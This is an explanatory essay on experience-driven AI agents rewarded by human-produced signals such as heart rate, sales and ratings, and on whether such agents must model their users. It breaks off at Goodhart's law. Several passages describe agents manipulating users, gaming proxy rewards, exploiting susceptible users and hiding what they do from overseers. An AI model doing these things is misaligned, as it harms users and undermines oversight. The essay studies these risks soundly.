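# Rewarding AI agents with signals that people produce: health metrics, sales, ratings and user-adjusted rewards

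## What rewards do experience-driven agents propose to learn from?

Experience-driven agents are AI systems that learn mainly by acting and measuring the results, whereas most language models learn mainly from text that people have written. These agents learn to increase a number called the reward. Some researchers want to base this number on consequences in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate, a shop's sales, a student's exam results or a diner's opinion of a cake. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this idea. David Silver led the research behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped to create reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward.

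Many of the proposed reward signals are numbers that depend on someone's body, purchases or opinions, and an agent may spend months pushing such a number up. A chess program's reward doesn't come from people in this way, because the rules determine who won. The value of the proposal therefore depends on how closely these numbers track what people want, and on what an agent can do to the people who produce them.

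### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error. The agent is the system that learns and acts, and its environment is everything it interacts with, including the user. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as last night's readings from a wristband, and takes an action, such as suggesting a rest day. It then receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy so that actions become more likely if they brought more reward than expected and less likely if they brought less. Silver and Sutton count any such adaptation as RL, whether it changes the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine how the network behaves) or only how the agent responds to feedback in its current context.

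The reward is a number produced by a reward function, the rule that turns what happens into a score. The learning algorithm receives only that number, with no information about its purpose. Somebody has to supply the rule. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) says the model learns to maximise "a reward that the person training the model establishes".

An agent rarely cares about one reward alone. The usual objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

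$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a hard training session lowers the reward by one point tonight, because the user sleeps badly, and then raises it by 0.2 points a day for thirty days. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent has a one-step objective, so it counts only the lost point and never suggests the session. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the later gains add up to about 3 points after discounting, so the return is about +2 and the agent learns to suggest the session.

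Silver and Sutton propose agents that live in "streams" of experience lasting months or years and would take steps that do short-term harm if they add to later success. A good fitness coach needs this ability. But adding up rewards over a long period also gives the agent credit for anything that raises later rewards, including changes in the user. The agent therefore gains by making someone easier to please next month, while an agent that optimizes only its next reward does not.

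Most large language models already go through some reinforcement learning (RL), with people supplying the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model that has learned to predict text writes several answers to a prompt, and people pick the better one or, as Kahn (2026) describes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, give a thumbs up or thumbs down. People cannot grade millions of answers, so developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgments. This model commonly gives each answer a score $s$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a wide gap means near certainty. RL then tunes the language model towards high-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard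 set-up, each episode is short, and developers don't wait to see how the advice worked out for a user who took it.

### Grounded reward and human prejudgement

Silver and Sutton think that training on human material, including RLHF, has taken AI a long way but will reach its limits. They wrote in April 2025 that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon would, and that progress from imitation alone was "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurement of the slowdown. They also argue, independently of any slowdown, that human data doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented, so they doubt that imitation alone can produce them.

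Proponents of experience-driven agents want training data that improves as the agent improves, and they think only the agent's own experience can supply it. In their view, an agent would soon outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial data. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which is software that accepts only valid steps.

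The essay proposes long streams in place of short conversations, richer actions and observations, planning that need not copy human thought, and a new kind of reward. Its main distinction about reward is between human prejudgement and grounded reward. Human prejudgement is a verdict on an action, from a person or a model that imitates one, before anyone has seen the consequences. Grounded reward comes from measuring the consequences. A doctor who reads a proposed exercise plan and marks it "good" has prejudged it. The user's resting heart rate after two months on the plan is grounded. The user's own report of how tired the exercise left them is also grounded by Silver and Sutton's definition, because it comes after the exercise.

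The test therefore depends on timing, not on whether a signal comes from a person or an instrument. Readers can easily confuse the two, partly because Silver and Sutton write of "grounded, non-human reward signals" shortly after offering likes and pain as examples. One of their footnotes is clearer, explaining that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience.

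They argue that prejudgement limits an agent, because it cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Kahn gives the example of move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake, and human raters might well have rated it poorly, but it later proved a key to AlphaGo's victory.

That example shows experts misjudging a good move, but it is less helpful for health or shopping. In Go, the agent is rewarded for exactly what its designers want, a win, and AlphaProof's checker provides much the same kind of reward for proofs. Silver and Sutton mostly cite systems that learned from rewards like these as evidence of superhuman performance, and they concede that such systems never moved from simulators with "singular, precisely defined rewards" to open-ended problems whose rewards look ill-defined. They argue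 that agents can now make that move because agents can operate computers and RL methods work on open-ended reasoning, but there is no finished example to support this argument. It is also debatable how low the ceiling is. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so raters can probably train a model to somewhat exceed their own ability, though not their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

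Silver and Sutton consider grounded signals plentiful and list 23 kinds. Some are physical or technical, such as distance, speed, energy consumption and error rates. Several are financial, including profit, sales and income. Others are closely tied to a person, such as hunger, health metrics, exam results, likes, pleasure and pain. By a rough count, people produce the values of about half of the 23, though an entry such as "success" could be counted either way.

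Most of the examples also use signals that people produce. When a user asks an agent to "improve my fitness", the reward function returns some combination of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. When a user wants help learning Spanish, the reward is their Spanish exam results. A cook's assistant learns from whether people found the cake tasty, and a medical assistant from how bad the user's headache still is. Silver and Sutton also mention agents that would work on carbon dioxide levels or the strength of a new material. The reward function would be a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback could adjust it over time, which Silver and Sutton consider a safety benefit.

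In each case the designer or user has a target, which is what they actually want, and the agent gets a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for it. The Spanish learner presumably wants to talk to people in Spanish, but an exam is easier to score. Silver and Sutton claim that learning from such signals "should ultimately lead to better assistance" than an expert who prejudges the recipe or the treatment. That is plausible where proxy and target move together, but optimising a proxy hard tends to weaken the link between them, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Grounding doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the signal reflects something that happened, not that it was what the designer or user wanted.

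### From "Reward is enough" to two new companies

The essay's confidence in reward goes back to "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver and Sutton with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Its hypothesis, as quoted in Sutton's slides on the Deep RL Course site, is that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The reasoning is that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complicated enough world. An agent that has to earn a profit, for example, would eventually need to count, plan, negotiate and predict what customers will buy.

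The 2021 hypothesis is about where ability comes from. If it is true, almost any reward will produce ability when the environment is rich and the optimisation strong, so the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer a reward that is good for anyone. The 2025 essay grants that an agent pursuing one signal does not seem like something people could steer towards whatever they want, and it offers the adjustable reward function as one possible answer. It adds in a footnote that the 2021 hypothesis may also cover environments that include people and rewards that come from their feedback. Awkwardly, the two texts together imply that the more fully the hypothesis holds, the more an agent rewarded through people will learn about everything that affects its reward, including, in large part, the people themselves.

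Both authors have since founded companies. Silver left Google DeepMind and set up Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence through RL. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted in June that it had no product. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the company is building a "superlearner" that uses no pre-training (the usual first phase of learning from vast amounts of text) and no imitation, and learns from the consequences of its actions in "a world built to teach it". They are investors, so their account deserves some caution. If it holds, Ineffable's first rewards may depend very little on signals from users, such as wristband readings.

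Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes as seeking intelligence from experience rather than from large data sets. The name echoes a design that Sutton had already presented at a research conference. The abstract of that talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, describes an RL agent that keeps learning in every component and keeps creating its own abstractions and smaller tasks. Sutton admitted in a July talk that nobody can build the full architecture yet, according to a Chinese report of the talk, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026).

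In the Sequoia Capital podcast conversation *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake". His reason was what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. On this view, an agent's picture of the world is always a rough approximation and has to keep changing. As an example, Sutton said he cared what the investors across the table were thinking, and he could not learn that from a simulator. He later said that an intelligent assistant "has to know what you want".

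Javed pointed to the coding tool Cursor as a commercial product that already learns from what its users do. As he understands it, Cursor pools data from a great many users of its autocomplete feature and periodically updates the model in one batch. He thinks this is inefficient for anyone who wants to teach the model something particular, because that person's lesson competes with everyone else's. He wants each user to have a version that learns from that user alone. Such an agent would depend far more heavily on one person's signals.

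Sutton has also proposed a reward that no user produces. In *对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), a July interview with Chinese media, he describes how babies examine a toy until they stop learning from it, then move to the next. He would like agents to measure their own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward. Such an agent might still study people closely because they are interesting, but its reward would not depend on their heart rate or approval. Sutton and his co-author have so far presented the health coach and the Spanish tutor only as examples in an essay.

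### Four ways a person enters the signal

Silver and Sutton list their signals without grouping them. Human-generated signals are those whose value depends on a person's body, behaviour, report or instruction. It helps to group these by how the person contributes to the signal. The contributions differ in who exercises judgement and when.

| How the person enters | Examples in the essay | What fixes the number |
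|---|---|---|
| Bodily measurement | Resting heart rate, sleep duration | A sensor, and the software that interprets it |
| Behaviour | Sales, visits, likes, exam results | What people buy, click or answer |
| Report | Taste of a cake, tiredness after exercise, headache pain | What a person says about an experience |
| Instruction | A stated goal such as "improve my fitness"; feedback that alters the reward | What the user asks the reward function to count |

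These categories overlap. A step count is behaviour that a body sensor records, and a like is a click that also gives some information about the user's opinion.

Bodily measurement looks the most objective, so take the fitness agent. A simple version of its reward might be

$$r = -a \cdot (\text{resting heart rate}) + b \cdot (\text{hours of sleep}) + c \cdot (\text{thousands of steps}).$$

Whoever sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ decides how many steps an hour of sleep is worth, because nothing in the user's body determines it. If a neural network learns the weights instead, they depend on somebody's feedback. The weights affect which behaviour is rewarded. With a large $c$, the agent does well by getting a tired parent out of bed for a walk at five in the morning. Measuring sleep also involves judgement. A wristband records movement and pulse, and software infers sleep from them, typically after its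 makers have compared its guesses with laboratory recordings that technicians scored by hand.

When a reward measures what people do, it depends on their judgement. Suppose an agent runs a shop and earns reward for each sale. The sale is a measured consequence of what the agent did, so it is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. But customers generally pay before they have used the product, so a sale reflects their forecast that it will be worth its price, based on the product page and perhaps the agent's sales talk. The sale is an outcome for the shop but a prejudgement by the customer, who can make the same errors as an expert giving a thumbs up and usually knows less. A reward that waited for returns or repeat purchases would come closer to measuring what the customer got out of the product. Exam results also depend on a judgement, but it is made by the examiner, who chose the questions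 and decided what counted as a right answer.

A person's report of how they feel is a judgement. A headache patient who says "four out of ten" has compared the pain with other pains, picked a number, and perhaps adjusted it for the listener's benefit. Silver and Sutton are right that this is better than an expert's guess about a tablet nobody has yet taken, at least for judging whether the head still hurts. But the patient can't tell nearly as well what the tablet is doing to the liver. A reward based on reports is therefore limited by what people notice and are willing to say, and this limit resembles the one Silver and Sutton object to in expert ratings.

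None of this applies in the same way to the yield of a chemical reaction, because the mass of product measured on the balance doesn't depend on what the chemist feels, wants or says about it.

Instruction differs from the other three routes because the user is judging which signals the reward should count, and how heavily. A user who asks for better fitness, and complains a month later that the plan is exhausting, is changing what the agent tries to achieve. But an instruction can be hard to distinguish from a report. "That week wore me out" may be a low score for last week's advice, to be added to the sum like any other reward, or it may be a request to give steps less weight in the reward function. The right response depends on which the user meant.

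## Must an agent model people to maximise the signals they produce?

An agent can earn reward from people's steps, purchases or ratings without modelling those people in much detail. How much detail it needs depends on how well it must perform, how many tasks it has, and what counts as modelling a person.

"Modelling people" can refer to three abilities. An agent *responds* to a person if its actions depend on what the person does, as an automatic door opens when someone walks up to it. It *tracks* a person if it holds information that varies with facts about them, such as their age or when they like to exercise, and that affects what it predicts or does. Even a small amount of such information is a user model. An agent *predicts* a person if it can work out what they would believe or do in response to various actions, including actions it has never tried on them. For example, a salesperson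 predicts a customer when they hold back a second discount because it would make the customer suspicious.

### A fitness coach with one bit of memory

Suppose a fitness agent can send one prompt a day, in the morning or evening, and its reward is the number of extra steps the user walks. Sixty percent of users walk 1,000 extra steps after a morning prompt and ignore evening prompts. The other 40% do the reverse. The agent can't tell beforehand which group a user is in.

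An agent that ignores users' behaviour can do no better than always sending the morning prompt, which gains an average of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 steps a day. An agent that knew each user's type would gain 1,000.

A very simple rule achieves most of the possible gain. The agent starts with a morning prompt, then repeats the last prompt if the person walked and switches if they didn't. Morning types walk on all of the first ten days, so they average 1,000 steps a day. Evening types miss the first day and walk on the other nine, so they average 900. The overall average is 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 900 = 960 steps a day, and the rule needs only one bit of memory, to store which prompt to send next.

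From the second day, that bit matches the user's type and decides what the agent does. It is therefore a user model, although nobody designed it as one, and an engineer reading the code would see only a variable for the next prompt. The agent tracks the user but predicts very little. It has no information about why evening prompts work, and if the user takes a job with night shifts, it can switch only after a prompt has failed once.

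Real people are less regular. Suppose users respond to their preferred prompt on four days in five, at random. The one-bit rule then switches away from that prompt whenever they don't respond. A better rule alternates until a prompt works and then always uses that prompt. It needs a second bit to record whether any prompt has worked yet.

| Rule | Memory about the user | Daily gain, regular users | Daily gain, irregular users |
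|---|---|---|---|
| Always send the morning prompt | None | 600 | 480 |
| Repeat what worked, otherwise switch | One bit | 960 | 651 |
| Stay with the first prompt that works | Two bits | 960 | 748 |
| Know the type from the start | Type given | 1,000 | 800 |

These are averages over the first ten days. The second bit adds no steps with regular users and about 97 steps a day with irregular ones. So when people's behaviour is noisy, an agent can earn more reward by keeping a fuller record of them.

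The record of the user can be kept outside the agent. If an app shows the agent yesterday's prompt and step count, the agent can use a fixed rule to choose the next prompt without storing anything itself. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a general case for designs of this kind in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model. It probably makes little difference to the user whether the information about them is in a neural network or in a log that the network reads.

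### The good regulator theorem and its repair

In the example, one particular agent gains from tracking its users. Several theorems are meant to show, more generally, that any successful agent must contain a model of whatever it controls.

The oldest argument comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication. A regulator is a device that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that if a regulator is as successful and as simple as possible, its parts must correspond to the parts of the system it regulates. Mathematicians call two such structures isomorphic.

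In their set-up, $S$ is the state of the system, $R$ is what the regulator does, and the two together fix an outcome $Z$. Success means making the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy is 0 bits if the same outcome always occurs and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. If a regulator sometimes answers the same state with different actions and gets different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome was already more common overall. So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy randomises only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator doesn't randomise at all. Its action is a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call that function a model.

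This is a very weak sense of "model". It implies at most that the agent responds to the state, and perhaps not even that. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the function may assign the same action to every state, so a policy of always sending the morning prompt could count as a model. The measure of success also fits reward poorly. If a user never walks, their daily step count is always zero and has no entropy, so a regulator that achieved this would count as perfect.

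The good regulator theorem is famous partly because of its title. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the original paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still dispute whether it proves what it claims. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, the best-known attempt to repair the theorem, quotes the mathematical physicist John Baez as saying he got stuck because the original paper doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion.

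In John Wentworth's repair, the regulator no longer sees the state, only some evidence about it, such as which prompts have worked. Its best action then depends on the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given that evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this part to cases where chance also affects the outcome, which suits people better. Wentworth also has the regulator store what it has learned before it finds out which task it will face. If the possible tasks are varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one task, an optimal regulator must store enough to tell the posteriors apart, which means storing all the information in the posterior.

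The irregular walkers show how this works. After one failed morning prompt, the chance that a user is a morning type drops from 60% to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 1} \approx 23\%.$$

A user is 77% likely to be an evening type after one failed morning prompt, and about 94% likely after two. In both cases the agent should try the evening next, so an agent that only sends prompts can treat these users alike. But suppose it may also have to decide whether to book a non-refundable evening class, which is worth the money only if the user is at least 90% likely to be an evening type. It should book the class after two failures but not after one, so it has to remember how many morning prompts have failed for each user.

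This is a good argument for tracking, but it also shows that designers can avoid tracking by giving the agent a single narrow task. The argument applies only to optimal regulators, so it doesn't establish how much an agent must remember to perform adequately.

### Agents that cope with many changes or many goals

Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps performing well across a large enough range of changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model, however its developers trained or built it. Such a model represents both which things occur together and what would happen if somebody intervened.

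In the proof, we tell the agent about a change and see what it would do, then mix different changes in varying proportions until its decision flips. Suppose a user on day shifts walks after an evening prompt 80% of the time and never after a morning one, while a user on night shifts walks only after a morning prompt, with unknown probability $p$. We tell the agent that the user works days with probability $q$, and raise $q$ slowly from zero. A perfect agent switches from morning to evening prompts when $0.8q = p(1-q)$. If it switches at $q = 0.4$, we can infer that $p$ is about 0.53, even though the agent never reported it.

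The theorem covers less than its title suggests. It applies only to an agent that must learn what has changed and then choose well without trial and error, whereas the one-bit coach fails once and switches. It is also limited to decisions that affect the reward without affecting the facts on which the reward depends. That includes a single prompt that leaves the user's schedule and tastes unchanged, but not months of coaching that change the user's habits.

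Richens and colleagues (2025) study agents closer to those that Silver and Sutton propose, because these agents take long sequences of actions that change the environment. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities stay fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.2$, it must succeed at least 40% of the time where a perfect agent would succeed half the time.

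Under these conditions, anyone who can query the agent's policy can extract an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each true transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof again depends on finding where a choice flips. In simplified form, the coach's goal is to get either at most $k$ walks from the next hundred evening prompts or more than $k$, and it has to commit to one of these with its first action. If evening prompts work 70% of the time, a competent coach chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 50 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90. The choice flips when $k$ is near 70, which reveals the probability.

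The limit on the error depends heavily on how deep the goals are. When the true probability is 0.7 and goals run to 101 subgoals, a perfect agent's error can't exceed 0.065. For an agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit is still about 0.20. With goals only two subgoals deep, however, even a perfect agent's error may be as large as 0.65, which is close to knowing nothing. Even a weak agent therefore needs a fairly accurate model for long tasks, but agents hardly need one for short tasks.

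Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The error shrank even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition. So good average performance may be enough to extract an accurate model, at least in an environment this simple.

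By contrast, the paper proves that an agent that cares only about the very next state may have a policy that reveals nothing useful about the size of any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which is rarely true with people. Short-sighted agents can therefore still need information about people, as the one-bit coach does. It looks only one day ahead, but it needs its bit because the user's type is hidden from it.

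Other assumptions of the theorem also fit people badly. It assumes that the agent can move its environment from any state to any other, but a tutor can't normally return a student who has learned Spanish to knowing none. It also assumes that the environment always responds in the same way, but users' reactions change over the months. The theorem is therefore better evidence that training pushes agents towards modelling people than that any given health coach contains such a model.

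A good world model also doesn't have to cover everything that matters to the user. Suppose a certain kind of prompt leads to an injury one time in a hundred. For a perfect agent with goals 101 subgoals deep, the formula permits an error of 0.014. That is larger than the risk of 0.01, so the agent could put the risk at zero. An agent could become very good at raising step counts without ever learning about the injuries, unless its goals depended on them.

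The theorem gives some support to the claim that capable agents must predict people, but only as far as the states describe them. If the states record steps and sleep, a good model predicts steps and sleep, and need not represent what the user believes. Representing beliefs becomes useful when the same visible situation can lead to different reactions, as when one user ignores reminders because she is busy and another because he no longer trusts them. Even then, a count of recent useless reminders might be enough. The theorem also proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

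Richens and colleagues show that an agent must know strictly more to cope with new surroundings than with new goals. If a user's long walks and good moods tend to fall on the same day, an agent can pursue many goals knowing only that they go together. But once something changes, it needs to know which causes which, for example when an injury rules out walking and the agent still has to keep the user cheerful.

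Work in 2026 relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers selection theorems for decisions under uncertainty. These theorems derive what an agent must contain from how well it performs. Both papers are closer to the case of a user, whose moods and plans an agent can't observe directly.

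How far the theorems apply in practice depends on the product. Silver and Sutton want a single agent to serve whatever goal its user states, over months or years. The proofs require roughly that combination of long horizons and varied goals. At the other extreme, a program that sets one price for all buyers to maximise this week's sales needs information about how total sales fall as the price rises, but none about any particular buyer.

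### User models inside language models

The theorems give the minimum that a network must contain to do its task, but it may contain much more. Language models are the obvious place to look for this, because they learn from text in which people constantly reveal who they are. Researchers usually look with a probe, a small classifier trained to guess a fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally while processing a text.

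In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict traits of the user from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model that is now several generations old. They had language models write 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a specified age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained the probes on the activations at that point. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age group, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

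They also tested whether changing this information changes the model's behaviour. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, then shifted the activations towards one kind of user or another without changing the question. They asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the kinds of user. With the more effective set of probes, it succeeded for between 93% and 100% of the questions, depending on the trait. In one case, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers shifted the activations towards a user of low socioeconomic status.

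The probes were less accurate with real users. When 19 people, most of them students or researchers, chatted with the system, the probes' predictions of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

The high scores on the written conversations can neither establish nor rule out a user model, because the role-played users had written their traits into the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little without a floor, the score achievable from simple features of the input alone. If a user writes "my grandchildren visited", a classifier that counts words can guess the age group without looking inside any model. Garg trained such a classifier on short runs of words or characters from the same conversations, and it scored between 92% and 98%. All the best reading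 probes fell within its margin of error.

Other probes pass the same test. In one case, researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using sentences about which number is larger, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The published probes reached 97% accuracy on the translations, while Garg's text classifier reached 49%, which is chance.

Garg's objection applies to the reading accuracies but not to the result about flights to Hawaii, because a word-counting classifier cannot explain why an answer changes when the question stays the same. Pushing a network's activations shows that the model can act on information about a user, but not how often it does so without intervention. The researchers also expected the trait to matter for the questions they used.

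Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, study what a model believes about its user rather than who the user really is. They use about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. After each one, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income, education, trust in AI and emotional state, and treat the probabilities it gives to the options as its beliefs. They then train one small map to compress the model's internal state into 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a copy of the model. Training adjusts the maps until the copy's answers match the original's. The copy sees the question but not the conversation, so any information it has about the user must come through the 128 numbers.

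The team applied this to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the 128 numbers changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. The edits were not very precise, because they also changed about 37% of answers about other attributes. In ordinary output, changing the model's estimate of the user altered its film recommendations, and changing the intentions it attributed to the user altered how often it refused requests.

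One comparison in this paper supports Garg's worry in a different way. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts in which users stated or strongly hinted at their traits. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on the beliefs that models formed from the main collection, where the researchers had planted no such cues. Probes trained on that collection scored around 0.7 on it. A probe that works when users state or strongly hint at their traits may therefore miss most of what a model infers about other users.

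The method is partly circular because it defines a belief as an answer to a question the researchers chose, and asking the question may produce a judgement the model would not otherwise have formed. Film recommendations involve no such question, so the editing results reduce this worry, but they don't remove it.

Other recent work supports this. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders that turn a model's activations into descriptions of the user. The decoders recovered the model's assumptions better than direct questioning did, and they predicted how its behaviour would change after targeted edits. The researchers warn that a model could infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's fears. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied systems that recognise a particular person,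 for example because a coding tool has put the user's e-mail address in the model's context. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, some frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, reported less confidence about their own behaviour and were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied a good deal between models and individuals.

These studies are decent evidence that language models track traits of their users, such as age, income and apparent intent, and that this information can affect the models' behaviour. They provide little evidence about whether the models predict users' beliefs and reactions, because a model can adjust to a trait by stereotype. None of these studies involved training an agent for months on one person's heart rate or spending, but they show that any agent that begins as a language model can already track its users before such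 training starts. Further training can then teach the agent to use this information, as in an experiment where a model learned to treat susceptible users differently from the rest.

### Why it matters that an agent models its users

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make the best-known case for building AI systems that don't model people. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good. A system trained on human feedback learns about the procedures. Their main worry is that this undermines people's ability to check the system.

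Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its designers test it on invented cities, and the proposals look sensible and come with persuasive arguments. If the system has information about transport but none about its reviewers, a good-looking proposal is fair evidence of a good one. If it also has information about what reviewers like, some of the proposal's appeal may come from that information. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, whose mark is then weaker evidence of how well they know the subject.

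A user who tells a health agent that its plan is working is auditing the agent, and may also be supplying its reward. If the agent has learned what makes the user say this, the report is weaker evidence that the plan works. Resting heart rate is harder to change through persuasion, so it is more independent of the agent than a rating is. But most users will hear about their heart rate from the agent, along with its explanation of what the number means.

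A second argument, from Kumar and Garrabrant, is that a system built with mistakes is more dangerous if it knows a lot about people, since it could use that knowledge to manipulate them or to hide what it is doing. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write. A user model supplies only the means to manipulate people, and whether an agent gains by doing so depends on its incentives. Kumar and Garrabrant add a more speculative concern, that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

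They concede that avoiding human models is difficult, because people's preferences are the most direct source of information about what is useful, and even a transit plan reflects passengers' needs. They suggest that an AI trained in a generated virtual world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Ineffable Intelligence's plan to train without any human text happens to resemble this suggestion, but it would no longer do so once the system took its reward from users.

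Some safety researchers disagree, arguing that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task. A physics system can get by with little such knowledge, even if people supply some of its feedback, while a sales and marketing system needs a lot, however its developers train it. These researchers also object that preventing a system from modelling people would mean giving up human feedback on how it reasons, because that feedback inevitably teaches it about its overseers. They think this oversight is more valuable than keeping the system ignorant of people.

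Garrabrant has since put more weight on what an overseer could detect. He argues that it is easier to check that a system isn't thinking about people at all than to decide whether its thinking about people is harmless. If he is right, agents rewarded through their users are harder to check. A detailed model of its operators would be a warning sign in a physics system, but a fitness coach has to keep some record of its user to do its job well. A bit that records "responds to evening prompts" looks much the same inside the agent as one that records "gives in after the third reminder". An overseer therefore learns very little from finding a user model in such an agent, and has to examine what the agent does with it.

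## Why does a signal stop tracking what people want when an agent optimises it hard?

Economists and social scientists knew long before language models existed that a statistic can become unreliable once someone uses it to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). He had central banks in mind. By the end of the 1970s, most of them were trying to control inflation through the growth of the money supply, relying on equations that linked the money supply to national income.

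Looking back in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, Goodhart (1992) called the failure of these equations "notorious", especially where the authorities had made that measure of money their target. But he put most of the blame on financial innovation, such as banks paying market rates of interest on more kinds of deposit, and he thought nobody could divide the blame exactly. He also objected when the British Treasury swung from treating the money supply as an almost infallible guide to denying that it held any useful information. So his own case supports the view that a measure that fails as a target may still be worth watching, which is milder than the popular version of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

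The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim in the 1970s, in a paper reprinted as Campbell (2011). He argued that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the more people will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. He cited police whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers avoided recording complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he hadn't committed. In Texarkana, schools paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

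### Four ways to lose the target

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind such failures, which often occur together. A fitness agent could run into all of them.

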